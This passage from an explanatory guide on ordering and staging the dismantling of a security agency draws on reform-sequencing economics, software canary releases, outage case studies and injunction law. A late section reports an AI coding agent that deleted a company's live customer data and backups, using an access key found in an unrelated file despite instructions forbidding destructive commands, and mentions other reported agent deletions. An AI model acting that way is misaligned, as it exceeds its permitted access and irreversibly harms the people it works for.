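The dissolution does not fully explain the killings, which followed a long history of sectarian abuse. Keeping Assad's army might have provoked a different massacre. But Syria shows a weakness in the advice to have a replacement ready, because the replacement committed some of the worst violence. A successor body needs discipline and commanders who can enforce it, as well as enough people to fill the old one's posts.

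### The case for going step by step

In the 1990s, economists argued about the order of reforms as the former communist countries had to decide whether to introduce markets all at once or in stages. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled this choice for a government that does not know how its reforms will turn out. They found that gradual reform may be easier to start, and that early steps should create support for later ones.

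An invented example shows why. Suppose a reform has two parts and a 60% chance of working. If it works, the government gains 100 points. If it fails, the government can keep it and lose 80 points, or reverse the whole reform and lose 60. Carrying out the first part alone reveals whether the reform will work, and reversing that part loses only 10 points, but the delay from going in stages loses another 10.

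all at once = 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36

in stages = 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 − 10 = 46

Going in stages is worth 10 more here, and its worst outcome is a loss of 20 instead of 60, so more people would agree to try it. The extra 10 comes from learning before making the larger commitment, as with quasi-option value. It disappears if reversing the first part means a loss of more than 35. If the government learned nothing from the first part, going in stages would be worth only 26, because the government would lose value to the delay and then take the same gamble.

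Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, explains how early steps build support. Some reforms work only together, so a country that has completed the first must eventually either adopt the rest or reverse it. If the first has gone well, voters will accept a less popular second reform to avoid losing what they have gained. Reformers should therefore start with the steps most likely to produce good results. For the Directorate, that favours ending the surveillance of critics, which many people would notice and welcome, before dismissing thousands of officers with families and friends.

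*The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1993), which presents an earlier version of the model, adds that gradual reform may be harder to reverse later. People who might hold back from a sudden, risky change will invest in a gradual one, and then they have something to defend. The spy-catchers who build a successor body would likewise have a reason to defend it.

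### The case for doing everything together

The argument against reforming in stages is that a government that starts with half a reform may never get the other half. *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints* (Martinelli and Tommasi, 1997) offers this as an explanation of why several Latin American countries chose radical reform. In its model, interest groups can veto measures that hurt them and governments cannot commit to later steps, so only far-reaching reform has a chance of success, even if it is quite costly.

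Suppose the army and the Directorate each have a privilege that harms the other. Each would lose 3 points by giving up its own privilege and gain 5 if the other gave up theirs. A package that ended both privileges would leave each of them 2 points better off, so both would accept it. But if the army had to go first, the Directorate would gain 5 points and then veto the second step. The army would foresee this and veto the first, so neither privilege would end.

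In the two-part example above, suppose also that opponents might block the second part of a reform that is working, and that being stuck halfway is worth −20. Going in stages is then better only if the chance of a block is below about 14%. That chance could easily be higher in a country that has just survived a coup attempt.

Roland finds a contradiction in a common form of the argument for speed, which holds both that reforms work only as a complete set and that a partial reform may stall for ever. If a partial reform is unworkable, the country cannot stay there for long. But this does not answer Martinelli and Tommasi, whose argument depends on who has a veto. A government can also be forced back to where it started, which is no better for the reformers than being stuck.

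The danger of reversal can also be a reason to go slowly. *On the speed of economic reform*, which simulated growth in the former communist countries, found that even a fairly small chance of reversal favoured gradual reform. In that paper, reversals come from uncertainty about which reforms are right, so a government that goes slowly has less to undo. Martinelli and Tommasi are concerned with opponents who block a step because it hurts them, even if it works well. A minister who hears that "the reform might be reversed" should ask which of these dangers the speaker means, because they call for opposite remedies.

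Losers who get nothing are especially likely to fight back. *International Organizations and Structural Reforms* (Galiani, Torre and Torrens, 2015) models reformers who have to compensate only a few of the losers. They push through an ambitious reform, and the uncompensated losers undo it when they return to power. The paper contrasts Argentina, which compensated few of its losers in the 1990s and later rolled back many reforms, with Brazil, which made more modest reforms and kept most of them. The losers in these models have votes and lobbyists, but dismissed officers may also have guns, so they do not need to wait for an election.

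### When uncertainty favours one large step

It seems obvious that greater uncertainty should favour small steps, and it surprised Kort, Murto and Pawlina (2004), in *The Value of Flexibility in Sequencing Growth Investment*, to find the opposite. They compared a firm that completes a project all at once with one that splits it into two stages. Splitting costs more in total but lets the firm choose the best time for each stage. The highest total cost at which splitting is still worthwhile, as a multiple of the cost of doing everything at once, is

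κ = [a^β / α^(β−1) + (1 − a)^β / (1 − α)^(β−1)]^(1/(β−1))

Here, a is the first stage's share of the benefit, α is its share of the cost, and β is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty rises.

Suppose the first stage accounts for half of the cost and 70% of the benefit, the interest rate is 6% and the market grows by 1% a year on average. If the market's volatility is 10% a year, β is 3 and κ is 1.22; at 20%, β is 2 and κ is 1.16. A firm that had to pay 19% extra to split the project would therefore split it at 10% volatility but do everything at once at 20%.

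A firm gains from timing two stages separately when the best moments for them are far apart. In a turbulent market, conditions can jump quickly from good enough for the first stage to good enough for the second, so the firm gains less.

This result gives little support to a minister who wants to dissolve the Directorate this week, because the firm that prefers one large step waits longer before starting than the firm that splits the project. In the model, both stages are irreversible, and the firm learns about the market by watching it, not by completing the first stage. If the minister can easily undo the first step or learn something from it, the model leaves out the main reasons for taking that step separately.

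Some parts of the plan may be better carried out all at once. Splitting a counterintelligence team between the Directorate and its successor for six months could leave the two halves unable to follow one suspect. If moving half the team first would teach nobody much, the minister should wait until the successor is ready and move the whole team in a day.

### What decides between the models

The minister therefore has to ask of each step whether it would teach her anything, whether she could easily undo it, how much more money and effort it would take to do it separately, and whether someone could veto what comes next. Being able to learn from a step and undo it usually favours going in stages, while a large added expense or effort, or a likely veto, favours taking the steps together.

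A government can often avoid the choice by deciding on all the steps at once and carrying them out in stages. Parliament could pass one law that ends the Directorate, creates its successor and guarantees the officers' pay, with each part taking effect once the government has met conditions set in advance. In the example of the two privileges, the army would have much less reason to fear that the Directorate would keep its privilege. But the law is only as reliable as the courts and parliament that uphold it, and a later majority could still repeal it.

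None of these models deals with armies or secret police. Roland also warns that his comparison may look biased, because it compares the case for rapid reform as it stood around 1990 with the case for gradual reform as it stood ten years later. The models help identify what the minister needs to know, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a veto is.

### A procedure for ordering the steps

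The Iraqi case and the models together suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down what each step needs before it can work, and what it would make impossible afterwards.
2. Among the steps that are ready, start with those that are easy to reverse and likely to reveal something.
3. Secure weapons and records before telling anyone that they will lose their job.
4. Settle people's pay before they leave.
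5. Have the successor body doing the work before the old one stops.
6. Leave irreversible steps until last, and drop those that no other step needs.

The first item mostly requires drawing an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. Any order that follows the arrows is workable. The arrows may form a loop. For instance, the Directorate cannot release its counterintelligence officers until its successor exists, and the successor cannot work until they arrive. The staff must then either carry out those steps together or break the loop, for example by letting a few officers set up the new office while still employed by the old one.

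The third item applies to announcements as much as to actions. In Iraq, many soldiers had taken their rifles home before occupation forces could collect them. An officer who learns a week in advance that he will be dismissed has time to hide his pistol and shred files. The minister should therefore keep the later steps confidential until she has secured the weapons and files, which may take only a day.

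Pay is settled when people know how much they will get, when, and from whom. The CPA first paid its stipends at nine centres, which took too many staff, then moved the payments to 159 bank branches. A ministry that works out these details before the announcement will avoid some angry queues. It should also pay people it suspects but has not yet judged, because stopping their money early punishes them and gives the innocent a grievance.

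Before ordering a step, the minister also has to decide who will carry it out. Bremer told ADST that he should have given the removal of Baathists to a panel of non-political lawyers instead of politicians, who applied it far more broadly than he intended. The Strategic Studies Institute concludes that such loyalty commissions can escape control and become very hard to abolish. Iraq's commission still existed in 2012 and had barred leading Sunni candidates from the 2010 election. The minister should therefore set an end date for any vetting commission when she creates it.

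### Where politics justifies a different order

An immediate threat of violence is the clearest reason to depart from the procedure. If an armed unit might try a second coup, the minister should take it off duty tonight, even if the finance ministry has not yet agreed to pay its members. She can promise the pay tonight and settle the details during the week.

The risk of a veto can also change the order of the steps. If the coalition behind the reform could collapse within a month, the law should go to parliament at once, even if the staff have not finished the list of functions. This makes the law vaguer, but a vague law is usually better than a perfect one that never passes, provided that the vague parts do not abolish anything the staff have not yet checked.

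Sometimes a community that suffered under the institution will not tolerate keeping it, even temporarily. The Kurds' threat to secede was a serious reason to end Saddam's army publicly and soon. In such cases the minister can often abolish the visible parts early, including the name, the uniform and the chain of command, while continuing to pay the staff and keep their records. Renaming an institution is a poor reform by itself, but here it would accompany real reform.

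A political threat should justify moving a step earlier only if that step addresses the threat. Fear of a coup is a reason to collect weapons early, but not to burn files. The minister's staff should write down who would block or harm the reform and how changing the order would stop them. If the staff cannot do this, the pressure to change the order probably comes from a wish to look decisive.

### The Directorate's steps in a new order

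The AI's plan breaks the procedure in several places. It suspends the surveillance powers before collecting the weapons, which warns the officers while they are still armed. It dismisses everyone in step 3, so the interception system would stop working three steps before its planned shutdown. Because it destroys the files in step 4, nobody could tell in step 5 which informants had reported on spies and which on the government's critics. It also includes no pay and no successor body.

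| Revised order | Place in the AI's plan | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the weapons | 2nd | A loyal unit to take and guard them; no warning to the officers |
| 2. Seal the archive and copy the staff and pay lists | Missing | Guards from outside the Directorate |
| 3. Suspend the domestic surveillance powers | 1st | A signed order |
| 4. Guarantee the officers' pay | Missing | A promise from the finance ministry; the copied pay list before the first payment |
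| 5. Pass one law that creates the successor body and sets the conditions for closing the Directorate | Missing | A checked list of functions |
| 6. Stop paying informants who reported on critics, and introduce the others to vetted handlers | 5th, for all informants | Access to the files; the first vetting decisions |
| 7. Move vetted teams to the successor body | Missing | The new law, and commanders who can control the new body |
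| 8. Dismiss the officers who fail vetting | 3rd, for all officers | Individual decisions, pay terms and a way to appeal |
| 9. Switch off the old interception system | 6th | A working replacement |
| 10. Repeal the founding law | 7th | A successor that performs every function the country needs |
| 11. Decide which files to keep | 4th, as the destruction of all files | The end of trials, and a chance for people to read their own files |

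The first four steps can happen on the same day, starting before dawn with the weapons and the archive. They stop most of the abuse and make a second coup harder, and the minister could reverse all of them within weeks. That evening, she could tell the public that the Directorate had stopped spying on citizens, which is the good news Roland would want voters to hear first.

The rest will take longer than 30 days. Vetting the officers whose work has to continue alone would take about ten weeks, so the successor could not have its full staff before then. In the meantime, the interception operators, who go through vetting first, can keep running the system under outside supervision and against lawful targets only. If the successor takes over their equipment, the minister can drop step 9.

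If the majority for reform in parliament looks fragile, she should bring step 5 forward to the first week. If some officers are likely to resist, she can also take their units off duty before sunrise on the first day. She has no such reason to bring forward the last three steps, because none of them would disarm anyone or protect that majority.

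## Carrying out the plan in stages, with a way back

Once the steps are in a sensible order, the minister has to choose how much of the country each one should reach at first. She could replace the Directorate's teams in all 20 districts on the same morning, or start with two districts and see what goes wrong. Software companies face this choice every day and mostly start small. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that Google's engineers had seen so many releases cause outages that they came to assume every new one might contain a bug, and the minister would be wise to assume the same about her plan.

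### How engineers release a change

Engineers call the small first release a canary, after the birds that miners carried underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how a team gives the new version to a small share of users, leaves everyone else on the old one, and compares the two groups. If the new version handles 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, only 1% of all requests fail, and the team can withdraw it before most users notice.

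The two versions have to run at the same time. A team that replaces everything on a Monday and compares the result with the weekend may mistake the start of the working week for a fault. Similarly, a minister who closed the Directorate in spring and compared the summer's crime with the winter's could mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the closure.

Engineers then leave each stage running for a period called bake time before they widen the release, because some faults appear only under heavy load or after hours of use. For slow jobs, such as encoding video, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. If a typical spy case takes the Directorate two years, most cases that start during a six-month pilot will still be open when it ends.

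After the wait, the new version must pass a check, called a gate. The team decides beforehand which measurements matter, ideally no more than a dozen, and how far each may differ from the old version's. If the new version exceeds a limit, software can roll it back automatically, which is quickest when the old version is still running. In blue/green deployment, the team keeps two complete copies of the system, so it can go back just by redirecting the traffic, but it pays for twice as many machines.

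The evidence on how much canaries help is thin. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users. But Waze was estimating its own results, and the post recommends the tool Waze uses. Still, the method is common. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that over 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens start with a canary. Dauginis and Chen expect companies to need such safeguards more as AI writes more of their code.

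### Switching something off before deleting it

Engineers also have a cruder method for machines that seem unused. They turn the machine off, wait for complaints, and delete it only if none come. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how the company did this while moving its systems to the cloud. Microsoft recalls that its engineers expected to find few unused machines, but about 15% of all machines were unused. The company now measures how heavily each machine is used, which is more precise than waiting for complaints.

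For the Directorate, a scream test means suspending a function before abolishing it. If the monthly report on student unions stops and no other agency asks for it, the country can probably do without it. But a lack of complaints is weaker evidence here than in IT. Staff notice a missing payroll system on payday, whereas the victims of an attack have no way of knowing that the Directorate would have stopped it. The loudest complaints will probably come from officers who want their jobs back. The minister's staff should therefore question the users named in their list of functions instead of waiting for complaints. They should also keep a suspended function restorable for at least one full cycle of its work, which for a unit that protects elections means until after an election.

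Running the old and new organisations in parallel gives better evidence. Google's engineers sometimes copy live traffic to a new version of a service, compare its answers with those the old version gave to real users, and then discard them. The successor body could likewise receive copies of the leads that reach the Directorate's spy-catchers and write its own assessments, on which nobody would act. After two months the staff would know which serious leads the new team had missed, and the old team would already have dealt with them.

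Google warns that the two versions can affect each other's results if they share stored data. Similarly, a new analyst's results can be affected if they call a friend in the old unit for the answer.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Before July 2024 it released new versions in stages, starting with its own staff. It also sent out small files describing new methods of attack, 10 to 12 times a day according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, but it did not release those files in stages.

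On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed the computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the program to check 21 values, but the program had only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected about 8.5 million devices in that time. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

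Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows installations were online again.

Four earlier files of the same type had worked, but none had made the program check the 21st value, so they never tested the broken part. The minister could mislead herself in the same way by first closing the Directorate in two quiet districts where it had little to do.

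Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, had two similar failures in late 2025. On 18 November its engineers were gradually changing some database permissions. As a side effect, a file that helps identify automated visitors more than doubled in length and exceeded the limit set in Cloudflare's software. The company sent a new copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes, so the fault spread everywhere even though the database change had not. For a while good and bad copies alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

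The failure on 5 December is the closest of the three to dismantling an institution, because it began when engineers switched off something they did not need. While gradually introducing a protective change, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it, and they turned the tool off because it had no effect on customers. This second change went through a system that reached every server within seconds, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for their kill switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on that kind of rule.

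Both companies already released changes in stages but kept a faster channel for changes that seemed urgent or minor. They had good reason to, because attackers change their methods quickly and customers want protection within minutes. It is hard to say how many attacks the fast channels stopped. But even a ten-minute trial on a few machines would probably have caught the faulty CrowdStrike file, because it crashed machines almost at once. Amazon's guidance, in a copy on Cloudaware's site, lists manual emergency workflows that skip steps as a common mistake. An emergency decree would be the minister's equivalent of the fast channel.

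Both companies have since fixed this weakness. CrowdStrike now sends its files to successively larger groups of customers, pausing between groups to watch for problems. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can stay on an older version of the files and that the program can detect repeated crashes and recover by itself. In spring 2026 Cloudflare finished moving most configuration changes to staged releases with automatic rollback. Its software now keeps using the last good file when it receives one it can't read. Staged releases can also be quick. One of Cloudflare's systems went through the process more than 50 times in a week.

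### Keeping the way back open

A ministry cannot restore an old organisation in seconds, so it has to spend money to keep it restorable. Suppose the minister wants to be able to restart the interception system, which takes 25 operators, at any time in the next year. If operators left as slowly as the American civil rights staff on full pay, about a quarter would go within a year, so she would need to start with a paid reserve of 34.

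The reserve should also practise. Before its outages, Cloudflare had emergency access to its systems, but only a few people could use it. The company extended that access and held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026. The Directorate's operators could restart the system once a month, under supervision and with test messages. This would also show whether the equipment still works. Keeping it working requires electricity, spare parts and a supplier still under contract.

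The minister's staff should write the stop conditions before the first stage begins. Each condition needs a number, a source for that number that the people running the stage do not control, and an action that follows automatically, such as returning the old teams to work. If the figures do not arrive, the staff should not let the next stage begin. Otherwise a district office could advance by failing to report.

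Every temporary measure also needs an expiry date and a rule for what happens on that date. If the suspension of the surveillance powers expired after six months, the Directorate would get them back even if parliament was just too busy to vote. The order should instead provide that the powers end unless parliament votes to restore them. A paid reserve should continue by default, because the minister would lose the ability to reverse the plan if someone forgot to renew it. Its budget should run until a few months after the last gate.

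The stages are for work that has to continue. The minister does not need a pilot to find out whether the country can live without the surveillance of critics, so that surveillance can end at once.

### What two districts can reveal

Suppose armed groups that the Directorate tracks commit 200 robberies a year across the country, spread evenly over the 20 districts. The successor takes over in two districts for six months. If it does the job as well as the Directorate, the expected number of robberies there is

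200 × 2/20 × 1/2 = 10

If robberies double, the expected number in the pilot districts is 20. Chance alone would produce 20 or more only about once in 290 such pilots, so a count that high would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. Starting small also limits the harm, because six months of doubled robberies would mean 10 extra in the pilot districts, compared with 100 if the minister had changed the whole country at once.

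She shouldn't wait for 20, though, because even if robberies had doubled, the count would often fall a little short. If the rule is to stop at 16, she has about a 5% chance of stopping a successor that is doing as well as the Directorate and an 84% chance of stopping one under which robberies double. The pilot is much less useful for detecting smaller increases. A 25% rise would mean 50 extra robberies a year nationally, and the rule would detect it only about one time in five.

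Smaller changes are easier to detect in larger stages. With six districts, the expected number is 30. Stopping at 40 carries almost the same risk of a false alarm as in the two-district pilot, but catches a 50% rise about 79% of the time instead of 43%. So it makes sense to look for large failures first and subtler ones later. Google recommends the same for software, starting with obvious signs such as crashes.

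The stages for the Directorate's work on armed groups might look like this:

| Stage | Shortest length | Conditions for going on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor assesses copied leads, and nobody acts on its conclusions | 2 months | It recognises at least 9 in 10 of the leads that prove serious | Stop copying the leads |
| It takes over in 2 districts | 6 months | Fewer than 16 robberies; the new teams pass an unannounced exercise | The old teams, still on full pay, return to work |
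| It takes over in 6 districts | 6 months | Fewer than 40 robberies; another exercise | The same, with more people to recall |
| It takes over in all 20 districts | 1 year | The successor meets the conditions in the closing law | The paid reserve and the stored equipment |

The staff should also watch the districts that have not changed. In the second stage, 18 districts still have the Directorate, and the staff should expect about 90 robberies there in six months. If there are 180, the cause is probably something other than the pilot, such as a recession or a new gang, and stopping the pilot would not help.

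### Why silence proves little about rare disasters

Now suppose that once in ten years the Directorate prevents a bombing that would kill hundreds of people. If the successor could not prevent it, the expected number of bombings in the two-district pilot would be

0.1 × 2/20 × 1/2 = 0.005

The pilot would almost certainly end without a bombing whether or not the country needed the Directorate. If the minister thought before the pilot that there was a 30% chance the country needed it, six months without a bombing should lower her estimate only to 29.9%. The 0.5% chance of detecting the problem is also far below the 21% that made waiting for information worthwhile in the earlier example.

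Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common a failure could be when none has been observed. If there have been no failures in n trials, we can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. This is because, if the rate were p, the chance of n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3. After 300 handovers of informants without a failure, for example, the failure rate is probably below 1%.

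A pilot in two districts for half a year covers one district-year. If no bombing occurs, that rules out only rates above 3 per district per year, or 60 a year nationally. The minister is worried about a rate 600 times lower. To rule that out by waiting, she would have to close the Directorate everywhere and see no bombing for 30 years.

The shortcut is rough for small numbers of trials, but the exact calculation is just as discouraging. Even if all four of CrowdStrike's successful files were fair tests, they were compatible with a failure rate of just over 50%.

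Exercises can supply some of the evidence about rare disasters that the quiet pilot can't. Officials from another ministry could pose as bombers buying chemicals, without warning the new teams. If the teams detected all 20 attempts, the rule of three would put their failure rate below about 15%, although real bombers may behave differently. Google has a similar reservation about artificial traffic, and warns that it can be dangerous in some systems because a test of billing software might charge real customers. Similarly, an exercise with a fake bomb could cause a stampede.

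Near misses are more common than disasters, so a pilot is more likely to include some. Suppose the Directorate handles 2,000 serious leads for every bombing it prevents. That is 200 a year, and about 10 would come up in the two pilot districts. The staff could follow each one and see whether the new team lost it, passed it on too late or spotted it only by luck. Ten cases are not many, but if the team mishandled five, the staff could see there was a problem without waiting for a bombing.

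Case files can show what the successor will need. Investigators could take the last ten plots that the Directorate stopped, find out where the first warning of each came from, and ask whether the successor would have received it. If most warnings came from banks, the successor needs a good relationship with banks, and if they came from one informant who trusts one officer, it needs to hire that officer. The investigators should choose the cases themselves and include some plots that the Directorate failed to stop, because officers who pick their own examples are likely to pick the ones they stopped.

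### Where the comparison with software fails

Unlike servers awaiting replacement, the Directorate's officers in the other 18 districts will watch the pilot and draw conclusions about their own future. Some will leave early and some will take files home. Others may exaggerate threats to make the successor look inadequate, or refuse to help it. The minister can reduce this behavior by guaranteeing pay and publishing what will happen to people at each stage, but she can't prevent it.

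Opponents can anticipate the stages too. Unlike a software bug, a foreign service that learns the pilot will last six months can deliberately stay quiet until the successor has taken over everywhere. This is another reason not to trust a quiet pilot, and possibly a reason to keep the dates of later stages secret, although parliament would have to agree.

Districts also affect each other. If robberies double because of the successor but half of the extra ones happen across the district border, the expected count in the pilot falls from 20 to 15, and the chance of reaching the stop condition drops from 84% to 43%. The neighbouring districts would also look worse, making the comparison even more misleading. The pilot's mistakes could also spread, as Cloudflare's file did. A faulty watchlist that the successor compiles in two districts could reach every border post in the country by the evening,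 so staff need to check what leaves the pilot districts as well as what happens in them.

Choosing who goes first is also harder for a government. Cloudflare tests some changes on its free customers before its paying ones. Nobody would accept a minister who tested a new security service on the poorest districts because they mattered least. Drawing lots would be fairer and would also stop her from choosing the easiest places. If only two districts are drawn, though, the staff should check that they aren't both places without security incidents.

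Finally, a workforce cannot be restored exactly as it was, the way a file can be restored from a backup. The paid reserve preserves some of its skills, but fewer people will return than left, and they will be older and probably angrier. A rollback may recover most of the Directorate's capacity to track armed groups, but not the informants who decided in the meantime that the state could not protect them.

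### When an AI carries out the steps

A gate is useful only if people have time to look at the evidence before the next step. On 5 December Cloudflare's change reached its whole network within about a minute, and automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident two minutes later. The alerts worked well but came too late to contain the fault. An AI agent that executes a plan could cause the same problem at every stage by moving on before people can review the evidence.

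The best-documented recent case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held live customer data, and deleting it took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

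Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that rental firms had customers at the counter the next morning and no record of who they were. The request that deleted the data also removed the backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore at the time was three months old. The agent's instructions had forbidden destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but that text is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible apology for almost anything.

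Railway did have a gate, which gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that there was no such period when a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers. As at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, the damage came through a route that the protection didn't cover.

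Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests. It had already had a warning when another customer lost a volume through direct deletion on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the grace period did not apply. However, when a different customer destroyed data with a command inside the database and asked for the same recovery PocketOS got, the reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two situations were very different. A backup may protect against one kind of loss and not another, so the minister should ask which kinds her copy of the archive covers.

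Later reports suggest that the problem persists. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish television series (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that speed, an agent could delete the personnel files of all 12,000 Directorate officers in 26 seconds.

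An agent can also pass a gate honestly without learning anything. If it suspends informants' payments and finds no complaints a minute later, it has met the condition "continue if nobody objects", but the informants may not notice until payday. Each gate therefore needs a minimum waiting time and a minimum number of cases, as well as a limit on harm, and the agent should not be able to change any of them.

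Telling the agent to be careful is not enough, as PocketOS found. The ministry should give the agent an access key that can prepare orders but can't carry out deletions, and keep a copy of the archive on a system the agent can't reach. The ministry should also build the delay into the storage system, so that it applies however a deletion is requested. Forty-eight hours may be long enough for a company that notices within minutes that its bookings have vanished. But months may pass before anyone opens a particular Directorate file, so the delay on deleting the archive should last at least until the trials are over.

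## Who can halt a step, and how courts weigh harm that cannot be undone

A delay before a deletion helps only if somebody has the authority to stop the deletion, enough information to see that it may be a mistake, and enough time to act. Without all three, the deletion will go ahead even if the step was planned as reversible. In the humanities case, the judge had the authority and eventually the information, but she ruled 13 months after the cuts.

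Once a dismantling has begun, a judge often has the authority to halt it. American judges have ruled on several since early 2025, using a test that ministers in any country could also apply.

### The test for a temporary halt

A lawsuit over a reorganisation can take years, so the challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the step until the court has decided the case. The judge considers four questions:

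- Is the challenger likely to win in the end?
- Would the challenger suffer irreparable harm without a halt?
- Would that harm be greater than the harm a halt would do to the other side?
- How would a halt affect everyone else?

Harm is irreparable if a payment after the trial would not make up for it. That can depend on who has to pay. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (Posner, 1986), a manufacturer of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor. The distributor stood to lose money, which a court can normally order the other side to repay. But the manufacturer was nearly insolvent and might never have paid, so Posner treated the loss as irreparable and upheld an injunction.

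The distributor also had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the injunction turned out to be wrong. A bond makes a mistaken halt less harmful, but few victims of a secret police force could afford one.

### Posner's formula

Posner, an appeals judge known for applying economics to law, argued that a judge in a hurry will sometimes be wrong and should choose the less costly mistake. The judge should halt the step only if

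P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the challenger is right, Hp is the harm of wrongly refusing a halt, and Hd is the harm of wrongly granting one. Harm to third parties counts toward Hp or Hd, depending on which error would cause it.

Suppose the Directorate's officers challenge its closure and have a 0.3 chance of being right. Wrongly letting the closure go ahead would bring a loss of 160, and wrongly delaying it a loss of 10:

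0.3 × 160 = 48

0.7 × 10 = 7

Since 48 is far more than 7, the judge should halt the closure, even though the officers will probably lose. With these harms, a halt is right whenever the officers' chance of winning is above about 6%.

The same officers might also challenge the collection of their weapons. If they again have a 0.3 chance of winning, but wrongly taking the weapons does harm of 2 and wrongly leaving them does harm of 100, the expected harm is 0.6 from allowing the collection and 70 from halting it, so the judge should let it go ahead.

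This is nearly the calculation used to advise the minister to wait, except that P, earlier the 0.3 chance that the country needed the Directorate, is now the chance that closing it is unlawful. A judge who thinks the closure is lawful but disastrous generally has to allow it, so someone besides the courts must also have the power to halt a step.

### Objections to the formula

Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, asked how anyone could measure P or either of the harms, and noted that the majority had not tried. He thought the formula offered "seductive but deceptive security" and would encourage lawyers to dress up their arguments with numbers. He saw no reason to have it if it added nothing to the traditional test.

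Posner replied that the formula only summarised the traditional test and was not a new legal standard. Other judges were unconvinced. In a concurring opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called the approach "intellectually diverting" and noted that the same court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards.

Swygert was right that the numbers are guesses, but this matters less when the harms are very unequal. In the Directorate example, a halt would still be right if the harm of a wrongful closure were 24 instead of 160. When the harms are roughly equal, the decision depends on whether P is above one half, and the formula doesn't help the judge decide that.

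More worryingly, the formula has no minimum for P. If the possible harm is large enough, someone with a very weak legal argument could stop an elected government from carrying out a lawful policy. The traditional test guards against this by requiring some likelihood of success.

The outcome also depends on whose harm the judge counts. Swygert thought the injunction was certain to bankrupt the manufacturer and that this was reason enough to refuse it. The manufacturer filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, although Posner doubted that the injunction caused this.

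### The Supreme Court's orders of July 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs and reorganisations. Unions, nonprofits and local governments sued, and on 22 May a California judge issued an injunction. On 8 July, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the injunction, so the layoffs could go ahead during the litigation. The majority held that the president's order was probably lawful but expressed no view on individual agencies' plans for carrying it out.

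Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result because those plans were not before the Court. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that nobody could tell whether this was ordinary staff reduction or an unauthorised restructuring without looking at what agencies were doing. The challengers had filed 68 sworn statements and the government one. The government had disclosed only four of the plans, which the trial judge read in private, and had refused to disclose the rest. Jackson also found it hard to imagine a court deciding the question meaningfully once the changes had happened.

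A general order to reorganise "consistent with applicable law" may well be lawful, and a court should be reluctant to block plans it has not seen. But the plans would cause the damage, and the government was keeping them secret. A challenger who can't see a plan until it takes effect has very little time to stop it.

The Supreme Court's second order, on 14 July, concerned the Department of Education. The department had announced on 11 March that it would shrink from 4,133 employees to 2,183, and a judge in Massachusetts had ordered it to take the dismissed staff back. In *McMahon v. New York* (2025), named after the education secretary and not the judge in the humanities case, the Supreme Court suspended the Massachusetts order too, and the majority gave no reasons.

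Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that only Congress can abolish the department, and that the ruling let the president in effect repeal laws by firing the people who carry them out. Many of the problems she described seem to be sequencing mistakes. Managers had asked some units which of their tasks the law required, but set the deadline for answering two days after the layoffs. Dismissed staff immediately lost access to most of their files, so they could not hand over their work. The law lets the secretary close certain offices only after giving Congress 90 days' notice and an explanation, and Sotomayor concluded that the secretary had given neither.

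### When the government calls the halt irreparable

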